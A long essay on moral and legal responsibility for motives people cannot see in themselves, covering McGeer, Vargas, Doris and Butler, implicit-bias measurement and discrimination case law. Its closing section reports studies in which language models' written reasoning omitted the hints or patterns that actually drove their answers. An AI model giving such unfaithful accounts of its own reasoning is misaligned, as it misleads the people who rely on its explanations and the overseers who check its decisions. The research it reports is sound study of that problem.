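McGeer called such attitudes "proleptic", meaning that they help bring about the ability they presuppose. On this view, the manager can be held responsible if she is the kind of person whom blame can make more sensitive to moral reasons, even if she could not have noticed the accent's influence that afternoon. Other people can point out influences that she does not notice herself.

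McGeer thought this avoided a problem for theories on which the manager is to blame because she could already respond to the right reasons but didn't. If she failed by chance, it is hard to see why she deserves blame. If she failed because she was lazy, someone can ask whether she could have overcome her laziness, and the problem returns, much as it does in Rosen's regress. McGeer's solution was to interpret "You could have done otherwise", when said in anger, as partly a way of urging the other person to do better and expressing confidence that she can.

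If the manager's motives are hidden from her, blame alone probably wouldn't make her fairer in her next interview. Trying harder might not help either, because she would still be bad at noticing how a candidate's voice affects her. She could learn to score written answers before meeting anyone, or to have a colleague check her decisions. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) argues that holding people responsible remains justified despite their limited self-knowledge, as long as they can improve and others give them the feedback and support they need.

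Whether blame improves people is an empirical question. Friederike Funk, McGeer and Mario Gollwitzer reported in 2014 that victims found punishing an offender most satisfying when he understood why they had punished him and changed his attitude. This supports McGeer's account of what people want from blame, but not the claim that they usually get it. Blame can also make people defensive or teach them to avoid their critics.

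### Vargas on circumstances

Manuel Vargas defended a similar theory in his 2013 book *Building Better Beings*. He argued that the whole system of praise and blame is justified because it tends to make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility* (2021) adds that human beings need such a system because they depend on cooperation, and holding one another responsible helps them follow the norms that make cooperation possible. It works partly through costly signals of who is fit to cooperate with. For instance, a manager who reopens a competition she thought was finished gives better evidence of her good faith than one who sends a polite e-mail.

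Vargas held that someone is to blame only if she was able to detect and respond to the relevant moral considerations in her circumstances, even if blaming her would do good. This ability can vary from one situation to another. The manager may judge written applications fairly but be unable to do the same when she hears an unfamiliar accent over a bad video link. Vargas's theory could therefore excuse her for the rejection, while giving her company a reason to change how it interviews people. McGeer required only that others can make her more sensitive to such considerations afterwards.

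The ability need not involve awareness. Murray and Vargas argued that Randy, who forgot to buy the bourbon, had the control that responsibility requires. On their approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the processes that direct a person's attention usually adapt to his aims without his conscious supervision. Randy's attention stayed on his paper when it could have shifted to the shop. To say the same of the manager, we would need evidence that her impressions of people adapt similarly. If they stay the same whatever she learns, she has less control over them than Randy had over his attention.

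### Doris's scepticism and his answer

McGeer and Vargas assume that people can direct their own conduct, at least with help. John Doris began his 2015 book *Talking to Our Selves* with an argument that they can never be confident of this. A "defeater", in his terminology, is a cause of someone's behaviour that she would not accept as a reason for it if she knew about it. The accent is a defeater for the manager. The argument runs:

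1. If a defeater produces someone's behaviour, she is not exercising agency, which means that she is not directing her own conduct.
2. People often fail to notice defeaters.
3. So in any particular case, they cannot rule out that one is at work.
4. So they are never justified in being confident that someone is exercising agency.

One of his examples was an experiment in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. Researchers at Newcastle reported in 2006 that people paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the price list carried a picture of eyes as when it carried a picture of flowers. Few people would give the picture of eyes as a reason for paying. Later reviews of similar experiments cast doubt on the effect. Vallor and Vierkant cite other such findings, including one that showing people their national flag led them to vote for more centrist parties,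 but note that researchers dispute how well these results replicate and how much they matter outside the laboratory.

The argument requires only that defeaters be possible, so it doesn't depend on any one experiment. But this also limits the argument, because people can be fairly confident without ruling out every possible defeater, just as they can be fairly confident that a bridge will hold without ruling out every possible defect. If unnoticed influences usually change only a few decisions in a hundred, people can often be fairly confident that a given decision was their own, although many small influences could add up. The manager has much more reason for doubt if her records show that she has favoured one accent for years.

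Doris rejected the sceptical conclusion because he thought it wrongly assumed that agency depends on accurate self-knowledge. Russell (2017), in *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics*, quotes his description of the people this assumption requires: "autonomous individuals engaging in reflective deliberation funded by accurate self-awareness". Doris held instead that people exercise agency when their conduct expresses their values, and that they work out those values and learn to live by them largely by explaining themselves to one another.

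These explanations can help even when they are inaccurate. Suppose the manager says she rejected the applicant for inexperience, and a colleague points out that she hired someone with less experience last month. She now has to apply the standard consistently or admit it is not her standard. After enough conversations like this, experience may come to determine whom she hires, which would make her explanation true of later decisions even though it was false of the first. Doris also thought that some flattering illusions help people live by their values. For example, a couple who overrate each other may find it easier to stay committed.

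Someone might plausibly come to direct her own conduct this way, but it depends heavily on whom she talks to. The colleague has to notice the inconsistency and be willing to mention it. If everyone in the office shares the manager's opinion of the accent, they will probably accept her explanation, and talking it over will only make her more confident. The applicant is the person most likely to object, and he may never learn whom she hired instead.

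### Butler on opacity as a source of responsibility

Doris thought people can be responsible despite not fully knowing themselves. In *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005), the philosopher Judith Butler made the stronger claim that this lack of full self-knowledge is one source of ethical responsibility.

Butler argued that nobody can tell the full story of how they became who they are. Other people cared for them, spoke to them and shaped what they wanted before they were old enough to remember it. They have to tell the story in terms that others understand and that they did not invent themselves. They also describe themselves differently depending on who is asking and what they hope to get from that person.

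On this view, people are opaque to themselves because they have always depended on others. Butler thought this dependence also makes people responsible to one another. Someone who recognises that she cannot fully explain herself has reason to be humble about her own account and patient with other people's. Butler thought that demanding someone be perfectly coherent and always the same could be a form of violence. An ethical person would keep asking others who they are without expecting a final answer.

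Russell likewise used Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* to argue that self-opacity can contribute to a good ethical life. At the start, Johann describes himself to an interviewer with complete confidence, while his wife Marianne struggles to say anything. Later she reads to him from her diary about not knowing who she is, and finds that he has fallen asleep. Russell connected Johann's certainty about himself to his lack of humility and of interest in other people. By the end, both are more at ease with not understanding themselves, and kinder to each other.

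The weak point in Butler's argument is the step from opacity to obligation. If dependence on others explains both why people are opaque to themselves and why they have obligations, it does not follow that opacity creates the obligations. A person who knew her whole history would still owe something to those around her. Butler's reasons for humility are more convincing. A manager who accepts that she may not know why she dislikes a candidate is more likely to listen when the candidate complains.

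Patience with the manager could also go too far, since the applicant may reasonably think he has more urgent needs than appreciating the limits of her self-knowledge. Butler did not want to abolish moral and legal judgement, and argued only that ethical relations involve more than judging. Some of the manager's ignorance also differs from the kind Butler described, because she can find out whom she has hired, even though she may never know how her childhood shaped the way she hears voices.

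### Answering without an explanation

If the applicant asks why his accent counted against him, the manager may honestly not know. This is a problem for theories that define being answerable as being able to give one's reasons. Vallor and Vierkant avoid it by drawing on the legal philosopher Antony Duff and the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who both understand answering more broadly.

Suppose someone hits another person without thinking, and the act seems as strange to him as to everyone else. He would still recognise that the victim has a right to ask why he did it. According to Vallor and Vierkant, Kiener holds that people can be answerable even when they cannot give the answer requested. Duff pointed out that there are many other kinds of answer. A victim may have no interest in an explanation and care much more about an apology, a remedy or a change in the person's behaviour.

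People may have to answer even for things they did not do. Suppose a woman borrows a friend's car and parks it safely, and a passing driver scrapes it. The friend assumes the woman did it. The woman owes her friend an account of what happened, and once she has given it, the friend has no reason to be angry with her. She should probably still help report the damage to the police. Kiener described a virtue, "moral ambition," that people can develop by answering in such ways.

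A case closer to the manager's is that of a doctor who misses a diagnosis, leaving her patient permanently disabled. Looking back, she has no idea why the symptoms suggested a different disease to her, and any guess might be wrong. Vallor and Vierkant think she is clearly still responsible. She can tell the patient exactly what she got wrong, help him get treatment and have a colleague review similar cases without knowing why she made the mistake.

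The manager could answer in much the same way. She could admit that she cannot explain the pattern in her decisions, apologise, arrange a new interview with someone else, and change how she assesses people. Most of this would not depend on whether the accent was her reason or only made her tired. That is a considerable advantage, because the applicant does not have to wait for anyone to find out. But as the borrowed car shows, someone can be answerable in this broad sense without being to blame. The apology in particular would mean something different if she had held him in low regard than if she had only been tired.

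In Duff's view, whoever demands an answer is also obliged to treat the other person with respect, listen carefully and be ready to respond to what she says. Vallor and Vierkant think such exchanges work because both sides are vulnerable. For example, a rejected job applicant has lost a job he may have deserved, and the manager who rejected him risks shame and damage to her reputation, which gives her a motive to change. Vallor and Vierkant doubt that the same can happen with machines, which do not feel shame.

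### Whether blame that works is also deserved

The usual objection to justifying blame by its effects is that good effects are the wrong kind of reason to blame someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace argued that blame is about a particular person and what she did, whereas a concern for good effects extends to anyone whom blame might influence. In rare cases, that concern could even favour blaming an innocent person. For example, a company might get fairer interviews from all its staff by publicly blaming one manager who had done nothing wrong.

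McGeer replied that a practice can have good effects only if its participants are not always thinking about them. She compared blame to friendship. Friendship makes the world better, but someone who helps a friend only after calculating whether it would do so is not much of a friend. People should follow the norms of friendship unless something unusual alerts them to a problem. In an example she took from Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett, someone will normally help a friend move house without hesitation, but should hesitate if the friend wants help moving a body. In the same way, people should blame only those who seem to have done wrong, even though the practice as a whole is justified by its effects.

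This is a reasonable answer to the worry about innocent people, but it does not show that the manager deserves blame, since the question was whether an unnoticed motive makes her one of the wrongdoers. McGeer addressed desert separately. She thought philosophers had focused too much on whether someone could have acted differently at one moment, and should instead ask whether a person who can develop morally deserves to have others urge her to do better. McGeer thought she does, and that withholding such feedback would fail to respect her as a person.

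The manager probably does deserve to hear what she got wrong, but so does a learner driver, and nobody thinks this makes it right to resent him. Anger may sometimes teach people better than polite advice, but that is again a point about effects. Derk Pereboom, who denies that anyone deserves blame in the traditional sense, still accepts some forms of blame because they protect potential victims, repair relationships and help people improve. McGeer's conclusion is close to his in practice, although she kept the word "deserve" and he did not. Their arguments give the applicant good grounds to confront the manager and ask for changes, but much less support for making her suffer for a motive she did not know about.

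### Whether demands for reasons encourage false ones

The other main objection is that asking people for their reasons encourages confabulation. People readily explain choices they never made, as the experiments with swapped photographs showed. If others accept the manager's explanation that the applicant was inexperienced, she has no reason to doubt it. If she admits that she doesn't know why she rejected the applicant, she may seem careless or evasive. Such a practice would favour people who can produce plausible reasons over people who admit they don't know theirs.

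Doris's account offers a partial reply, because even a false explanation commits the manager to a standard that others can hold her to. The Lund experiments also suggest that defending a choice can change what people choose later. This can do harm as well as good. After telling one applicant that he lacked experience, the manager may start to demand more experience than the job requires. She would then be consistent, but she would be turning away good candidates for a reason she had made up.

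The objection is strongest against a practice that accepts an explanation as a complete answer. It has less force if people can say "I don't know" without penalty, as long as they then help to find out and put things right. The applicant could ask the manager what evidence would change her mind, or how she had treated other people with similar experience. The manager could not answer those questions just by thinking of a good reason. Her colleagues could also ask her to write down her criteria before she meets any applicants, so that they can compare her decisions with them.

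## Hidden prejudice in ethics and in law

Prejudice is a hard case for any view about hidden motives because it can deprive other people of a job or a fair trial, yet many who act on it sincerely reject it. Psychologists and philosophers use the term "implicit bias" for prejudiced judgement and behaviour that is relatively unconscious and automatic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017). For example, Frank believes women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home, but he may still associate women with the home, which may lead him to hire a man over an equally qualified woman. The manager who rejected an applicant for his accent showed implicit bias if she unknowingly took the accent as a sign of low ability.

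### Measuring implicit bias

People may not know they have a hidden prejudice or may not want to admit it, so psychologists look for it indirectly. Their best-known method is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the race version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings switch. Someone who is consistently faster in the first round gets a score that indicates an automatic preference for white people.

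*Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) reports that twenty years of research had established that attitudes and stereotypes guide people's judgements and behaviour, sometimes without their awareness. But a person's score on an indirect test of these attitudes, such as the Implicit Association Test (IAT), is a poor predictor of what that person will do. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared the IAT and three similar tests against 250 related outcomes. IAT scores had a statistically reliable link with about 60% of the outcomes, but the average correlation was only 0.079, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. The average correlations for the other tests ranged from 0.028 to 0.098.

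Researchers disagree about how much such small effects matter. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias*, from June 2026, describes the IAT's ability to predict real-world discrimination as modest, but says even small effects may have meaningful consequences for society. An effect that barely helps predict how one interviewer will treat one applicant could still keep many people from getting jobs if thousands of interviewers share it.

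Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) is more critical, pointing out that different implicit measures agree poorly with one another and that the IAT often predicts behaviour less well than asking people about their attitudes. Once researchers allow for measurement error, they can often explain the results as well by assuming one attitude per person as by assuming separate conscious and unconscious ones. If so, the tests may mostly detect prejudice that people could report if they were willing to. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), a joint project by psychologists on opposing sides of this continuing dispute, begins by noting that earlier reviews reached different estimates of how well the measures predict behaviour.

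Weak tests do not show that discrimination is rare. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often than applicants with similar résumés and Black-sounding names. The experiment could not show whether the employers knew they were discriminating.

### Whether people can detect their own bias

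In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on Implicit Association Tests about five pairs of social groups before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly accurate. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications, all of which Hahn had run or closely supervised. The average correlation between a person's predictions and scores was 0.56 after correction. It was higher in laboratories (0.61) than online (0.37), and higher among students (0.60) than among the general public (0.36).

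These figures measure whether people know which of their biases are stronger than others. People can rank their biases correctly and still underestimate all of them. According to *Awareness and Calibration*, people tend to call their biases mild even when they correctly predict which are stronger.

People might also predict their IAT scores well just by knowing which groups their society looks down on. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, using five IATs on gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge explained part of the accuracy, but people's predictions of their own scores were better than the predictions of randomly chosen others. This advantage appeared in a comparison similar to the one with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had demanded.

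However, someone who knows that she openly dislikes a group can guess her IAT score from that. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments, with 6,794 people, designed to rule this out. The experiments gave people new attitudes towards unfamiliar targets, using information that shifted stated attitudes one way and implicit ones the other. On average, people's predictions followed their stated attitudes. Among people whose two attitudes pointed in opposite directions, predictions had almost no relation to implicit scores (0.06, compared with 0.35 among those whose attitudes agreed). *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* had earlier reached a similar conclusion with 4,448 people.

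People probably infer their biases from other things they know about themselves. But an attitude that a researcher created a few minutes ago may be harder to detect than unease someone has felt for years.

The philosopher Jules Holroyd argued that people have only "observational" awareness of their implicit attitudes, meaning that they infer them from their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that Hahn's participants predicted their behaviour on the test before taking it. But they could have relied on memories of how they had behaved elsewhere. Either way, someone can know she has a bias and still not notice when it affects a decision.

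### Verdicts on a biased act

In a series on The Brains Blog (2016), the philosopher Keith Frankish described Jo, who sincerely says that Black people are no less trustworthy than white people but consistently behaves as if they were. Suppose Jo runs a shop. She lets a white customer return a coat without a receipt or identification. An hour later, a Black customer returns a similar coat, and she asks him for both. She thinks she asked because he seemed nervous.

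Levy argues that responsibility requires awareness of what makes an act wrong, so he would excuse Jo for the discrimination. Jo knows that she is asking for identification but not that she is asking because of the customer's race. Levy also argued that implicit attitudes respond to evidence only patchily, and that this makes it hard to treat them as the person's own view of the world.

Jennifer Saul reached a similar verdict in 2013. She thought people should not be blamed for a bias if they are completely unaware of it and have it only because they live in a prejudiced culture. Learning that they are probably biased does not instantly let them control the bias, so they are not to blame for still having it. But she thought they can be to blame if they then do nothing about it. She also worried that people who expect blame will be less willing to admit they might be biased.

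Others would say that Jo's act expresses an attitude of hers, whatever she believes about herself. Brownstein argued that implicit biases can reflect what people care about, and that people can be responsible for them on that basis. Jo's consistency supports this reading. However, a quick association may show only that she is familiar with a stereotype. Someone who has seen many films with Black criminals may associate Black people with crime without believing the association is accurate. This is a good reason not to condemn anyone for an IAT score, but it is a weaker defense of Jo, because she treated a customer as untrustworthy and has done so before.

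Brownstein also considered whether implicit bias is no individual's responsibility, because it results from segregation, discriminatory laws and other legacies of inequality. He was sympathetic to such explanations but thought individuals matter too. For example, segregation can explain why many shopkeepers are biased, but it does not determine what any one of them should do about her bias.

Holroyd puts more weight on precautions. She argued in 2012 that people can often influence their biases, or the effects of those biases, indirectly, so a lack of direct control is not enough to excuse them. Jo could have made it a rule to ask everyone for a receipt, which would have spared the customer the insult even if her opinion of him had stayed the same. In *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Biases*, on The Brains Blog, Holroyd and Joseph Sweetman suggested that biases may differ in how aware people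 are of them and whether people are responsible for them, so it may be a mistake to apply a single verdict to every case.

Robin Zheng proposed asking whether people are accountable for such acts, and setting aside whether the acts are attributable to them. On this approach, Jo can owe the customer an apology and a change in how she handles returns even if the bias reflects little of who she is.

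These philosophers disagree most about what Jo did before anyone had given her reason to suspect herself of prejudice. Once Jo has such a reason, even Saul would allow others to blame her for ignoring it. Levy's position is harder to apply, since a warning does not make Jo aware that race is affecting this particular decision. He could still blame her for knowingly neglecting a precaution.

### When everyone has heard of bias

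In 1999 the psychologist John Bargh wondered how anyone could be held responsible for stereotyping if it happens without awareness or intention. Washington and Kelly, in *Who's Responsible for This?*, replied that responsibility depends on the knowledge available around a person as well as on what is in her mind. A shopkeeper in 1950 might have had no way to learn that people can discriminate without realising it, but Jo could have learned it from a newspaper or a staff training day.

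Jo may truthfully say that she did not know race was affecting her, but to be excused she must therefore also have had no reason to think it might be, which is much less likely. Similarly, drivers cannot see what is in the blind spot beside their car, but they know the blind spot is there, so others expect them to turn their heads before changing lanes.

Jo may know that people in her position are often biased, but she can't tell from this general knowledge whether she was biased that afternoon. She also has a duty to act on it only if she can do something useful, such as asking everyone for a receipt.

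Scientific doubts about the IAT do not remove the duty, because Jo could reasonably dismiss her own score as nearly meaningless and still know about the résumé experiments.

### Intention and motive in criminal law

Courts face the same problem and have to resolve it, though criminal courts can usually avoid it because prosecutors normally have to prove what a defendant intended or knew, not why. In England or the United States, a man who intentionally kills his dying wife can be guilty of murder whether he did it to end her pain or to get her money. His motive may affect the sentence or help to prove that he did it, but a good motive is generally no defence.

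A thief can therefore be convicted even if he has no idea whether he stole a watch out of greed, envy or boredom. The court needs to know only that he meant to take it and keep it. A defendant who was not conscious of acting at all, as Parks claimed, has a much better defence than one who misunderstood his reasons. Motive does matter under hate-crime laws, which make prejudice part of the offence or a ground for a longer sentence.

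Employers, by contrast, may usually reject an applicant for almost any reason. The law forbids only certain reasons, such as race or sex, so a court often cannot tell whether a rejection was lawful without finding out why it happened. British and American law do not list accent among the forbidden reasons, but they do list national origin, which is closely connected to accent. The manager's rejection of the man could therefore be unlawful even though she was not aware of breaking any rule.

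### Nagarajan and subconscious grounds

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered unconscious motives in 1999. Mr Nagarajan had brought several race discrimination cases against London Regional Transport. He then applied for a job there and failed the interview, although he had already done the same work for months without complaint. Thompsons' *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport [1999] IRLR 572 House of Lords*, a summary by a trade union law firm, explains that one interviewer gave him one out of ten for articulacy and noted that he was "very anti-management". She could only have got that idea from his earlier complaints.

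An employment tribunal found that interviewers had "consciously or subconsciously" victimised a job applicant, and awarded him £2,500. Victimisation here meant treating someone worse for having complained of discrimination. Two higher courts sided with the employer, and the Court of Appeal could not see how anyone could victimise a person subconsciously. A majority in the House of Lords restored the tribunal's decision. Lord Nicholls wrote that "we do not always recognise our own prejudices" (quoted in *Bias may not be intentional*, a summary of the case). A tribunal may conclude that an employer rejected someone because of race even if the employer sincerely believes that race had nothing to do with it.

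British judges often say that motive is irrelevant in such cases. By "motive" they mean a further aim or attitude, such as hostility or a wish to help. They still look for the ground of the decision, which is close to a motivating reason, so this is consistent with what Lord Nicholls decided. In a 1990 case, a council let people of state pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay when his wife of the same age did not. The council had discriminated by sex, even though it meant to help pensioners.

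A forbidden ground need not be the only reason for the treatment. Lord Nicholls held that it is enough for race to have had a "significant influence" on the outcome. Lady Simler restated the law in similar terms in the UK Supreme Court's *Augustine (Appellant) v Data Cars Limited (Respondent)* (2026), a case about a part-time driver. Treatment is generally on a forbidden ground if that ground influenced it consciously or subconsciously, even if it was not the main reason.

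By this standard, the manager's sincerity would not protect her employer if she took the accent as a sign of low ability. If the accent only made the man's answers tiring to follow, her employer could more plausibly argue that his origin was not the reason for her decision. Nagarajan's employer was liable as an organisation, and nobody had to show that the interviewer was a bad person. This makes it easier to defend a rule that applies whether or not people are aware of their reasons, because compensating someone for unfair treatment does not mean condemning the person who treated them unfairly.

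### Discriminatory purpose in the United States

The US Supreme Court took a narrower approach to the Constitution in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. had challenged a test of verbal ability that Black candidates failed about four times as often as white ones. The Court held that a law or government practice violates the guarantee of equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose, and that affecting one race more is not enough. It accepted that a court can infer such a purpose from all the facts, including the unequal effect. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, it added that officials must have chosen a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

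The law professor Charles Lawrence criticised the requirement to prove discriminatory purpose in his 1987 article "The Id, the Ego, and Equal Protection". He thought it assumed that people who discriminate know they are doing so, and he gave two reasons why they often do not. People who believe racism is wrong may push racist thoughts out of awareness to avoid guilt. People also absorb beliefs about race from their culture so early and so often that the beliefs seem like plain observations. The requirement therefore leaves much of the harm of racism without a remedy.

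Lawrence proposed that courts look at the cultural meaning of government actions. One of his examples was a street closure in Memphis that kept mostly Black traffic out of a white neighbourhood. He argued that if people in that society would generally see such a barrier as a message about race, judges should examine it as strictly as an openly racial rule, without first finding out what any official was thinking. But judges would then have to interpret a culture whose unnoticed prejudices they may share.

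Justice Thurgood Marshall raised that problem in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). The prosecutor at James Batson's burglary trial had used peremptory challenges, which require no stated reason, to remove all four Black people from the pool of possible jurors. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor may not remove jurors because of their race, and that a defendant can prove discrimination from what happened at his own trial. If the facts suggest discrimination, the prosecutor must offer a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether race was the real reason.

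Marshall agreed with the decision but doubted that it would end the discrimination. He warned that unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" but not a white juror who behaved identically. A judge with the same bias might then accept this as the reason for removing the juror, and neither of them would be lying. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory challenges.

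Some states have since moved in his direction. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Washington State adopted a rule under which judges ask whether an objective observer who knows about unconscious bias could see race as a factor in a peremptory challenge. The rule does not require proof that the lawyer meant to discriminate. Arizona abolished peremptory challenges in 2022.

### How courts infer a motive

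Few people admit to discriminating, and those who don't know that they have done it cannot admit it. Courts therefore rely on other evidence. In US employment cases, they often follow a sequence from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

1. The applicant shows that he was qualified and that the employer rejected him and kept looking.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason.
3. The applicant tries to show that this was not the real reason.

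At the third step, comparisons are often the most useful evidence. If the manager says she rejected the man because he had only two years of experience, he can ask whether she hired anyone else with two years or less. He can also point out that she changed her explanation, first citing his experience and later his manner, or that she skipped a step in the company's usual procedure. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination partly from the fact that the employer's explanation is false.

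Courts use similar methods to look for prejudice in jury selection. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court noted that a prosecutor had removed 41 of 42 prospective Black jurors over six trials of the same man. At the last trial, he asked the five Black jurors he removed a total of 145 questions, but asked the 11 white jurors who served a total of 12.

British law also lets some workers get an explanation early. As the UK Supreme Court described, part-time workers can demand a written statement of the reasons for worse treatment. The employer has 21 days to answer, and a tribunal can sometimes draw conclusions from a failure to reply. The statement puts one version of the reasons on record, which the worker can compare with the employer's conduct.

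Psychologists can change one feature of a situation and measure the effect, but a court can only examine what happened. Two job applicants usually differ in many ways, and if a manager hires one person a year, the court may have nobody to compare an applicant with. Someone who confabulates, giving a plausible but false reason they believe, may be harder to catch than a clumsy liar if they stick to that reason.

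A false explanation may be a lie to cover up prejudice or an honest mistake, and Lord Nicholls's approach makes it unnecessary to decide which. American law is less clear. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), four justices wrote that sex plays a part in a decision if a truthful employer, asked for her reasons at the time, would have named it. A manager who does not know that sex influenced her could answer truthfully without mentioning it. But in *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the ban on treating employees worse because of race also covers stereotyped thinking and other less conscious bias.

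### Rules that do not ask about motive

Discrimination law can also address hidden motives without requiring proof of motive. Under a disparate-impact rule, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that result. The Supreme Court adopted this interpretation of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

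National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* (2026) sets out the usual test. The applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

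The British equivalent is indirect discrimination. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older civil servants and those from ethnic minorities were less likely to pass a test for promotion, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they had to show only that the test put their group, and them, at a disadvantage. They did not have to explain the difference, as Thompsons reported. The employer could still try to justify the test.

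Such rules can also apply to decisions based on impressions. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, lost four promotions to white colleagues. Her supervisors had used their own judgement rather than formal criteria. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims against such practices, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that subconscious stereotypes might otherwise remain a problem. The rejected applicant could therefore challenge the employer's unstructured interviews without proving what the manager thought of his accent. But he would need figures on many applicants, and he might never learn whether prejudice was why he didn't get the job. US law also allows punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

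### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

Since 2025 the US government has largely stopped enforcing these rules. An executive order that April directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. On 15 September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, the law firm Dorsey (2025) reported.

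The changes went furthest under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, such as universities and hospitals. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its rules (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, Federal Register, 2025). The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under those provisions, so McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, concluded that recipients would no longer face disparate-impact investigations under Title VI. Other agencies followed, including the Education Department, which announced its change in *U.S. Department of Education Removes Disparate Impact Title VI Regulations* (2026).

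Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, has not changed. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw most of its 1978 guidance on how to test selection procedures for unequal effects, known as disparate impact. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) notes that liability comes from the statute, so withdrawing the guidance would not by itself end disparate impact claims. On 28 October the commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind separate guidance on applicants with criminal records. Private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), and some state laws also forbid it. But workers who sue can no longer expect federal investigators to build their case.

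In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's lawyers also proposed a different understanding of the rule. They argued that the EEOC's guidelines raise constitutional problems because employers could be liable for unequal effects alone, and might make decisions by race to avoid liability. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the lawyers would use statistics on unequal effects mainly to identify practices that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The opinion does not bind the courts, but if judges adopted it, they would again have to ask about intention, and an employer whose managers were biased without knowing it would be much harder to hold liable.

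## Whether AI systems can report why they did something

Suppose the manager's company has a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, read the written applications instead of relying on interviewers' impressions. The model recommends rejecting the man. When an employee asks why, it answers that he lacks experience. That may be the reason, or the name of his home town may have counted against him. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. The man may indeed lack experience, but the model's explanation is still unfaithful if that isn't why it recommended rejecting him.

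### How a model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns them into long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares activations to activity in a brain. A series of layers changes these numbers in turn, and the last layer gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

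Training adjusts billions of numerical settings in a model's layers until the model does its tasks well. Nobody writes the rules for what happens in those layers, so the model's makers have to investigate afterwards how it does the tasks. Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at Anthropic, said on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that models are "almost grown" and that they often select words some way before producing them.

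When the member of staff asks for a reason, the model processes the application, its own recommendation and the question as one text, and continues it as it would any other text. It can draw on internal results it computed from the earlier text, so information about what influenced its recommendation may still be available, but nothing forces it to use that information. Training mostly teaches it to produce explanations like those people write or approve of, and people who explain a rejection mention experience far more often than home towns. The model could therefore give a convincing explanation from general knowledge about hiring, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their own choices.

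Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to describe the decision accurately than an explanation given afterward, because it becomes part of the model's input as it continues, and a long calculation may depend on it. But the answer can also depend on things the written steps leave out, and a model may reach an answer early and then write steps that lead to it.

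### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested AI models' written reasoning with a method much like the stocking experiment. They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and arranged the examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on new questions, but the pattern never appeared in their reasoning, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a critical review. When that option was wrong, the models still produced detailed arguments for it. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

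In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models that reason at length. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only about 25% of those cases, and in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

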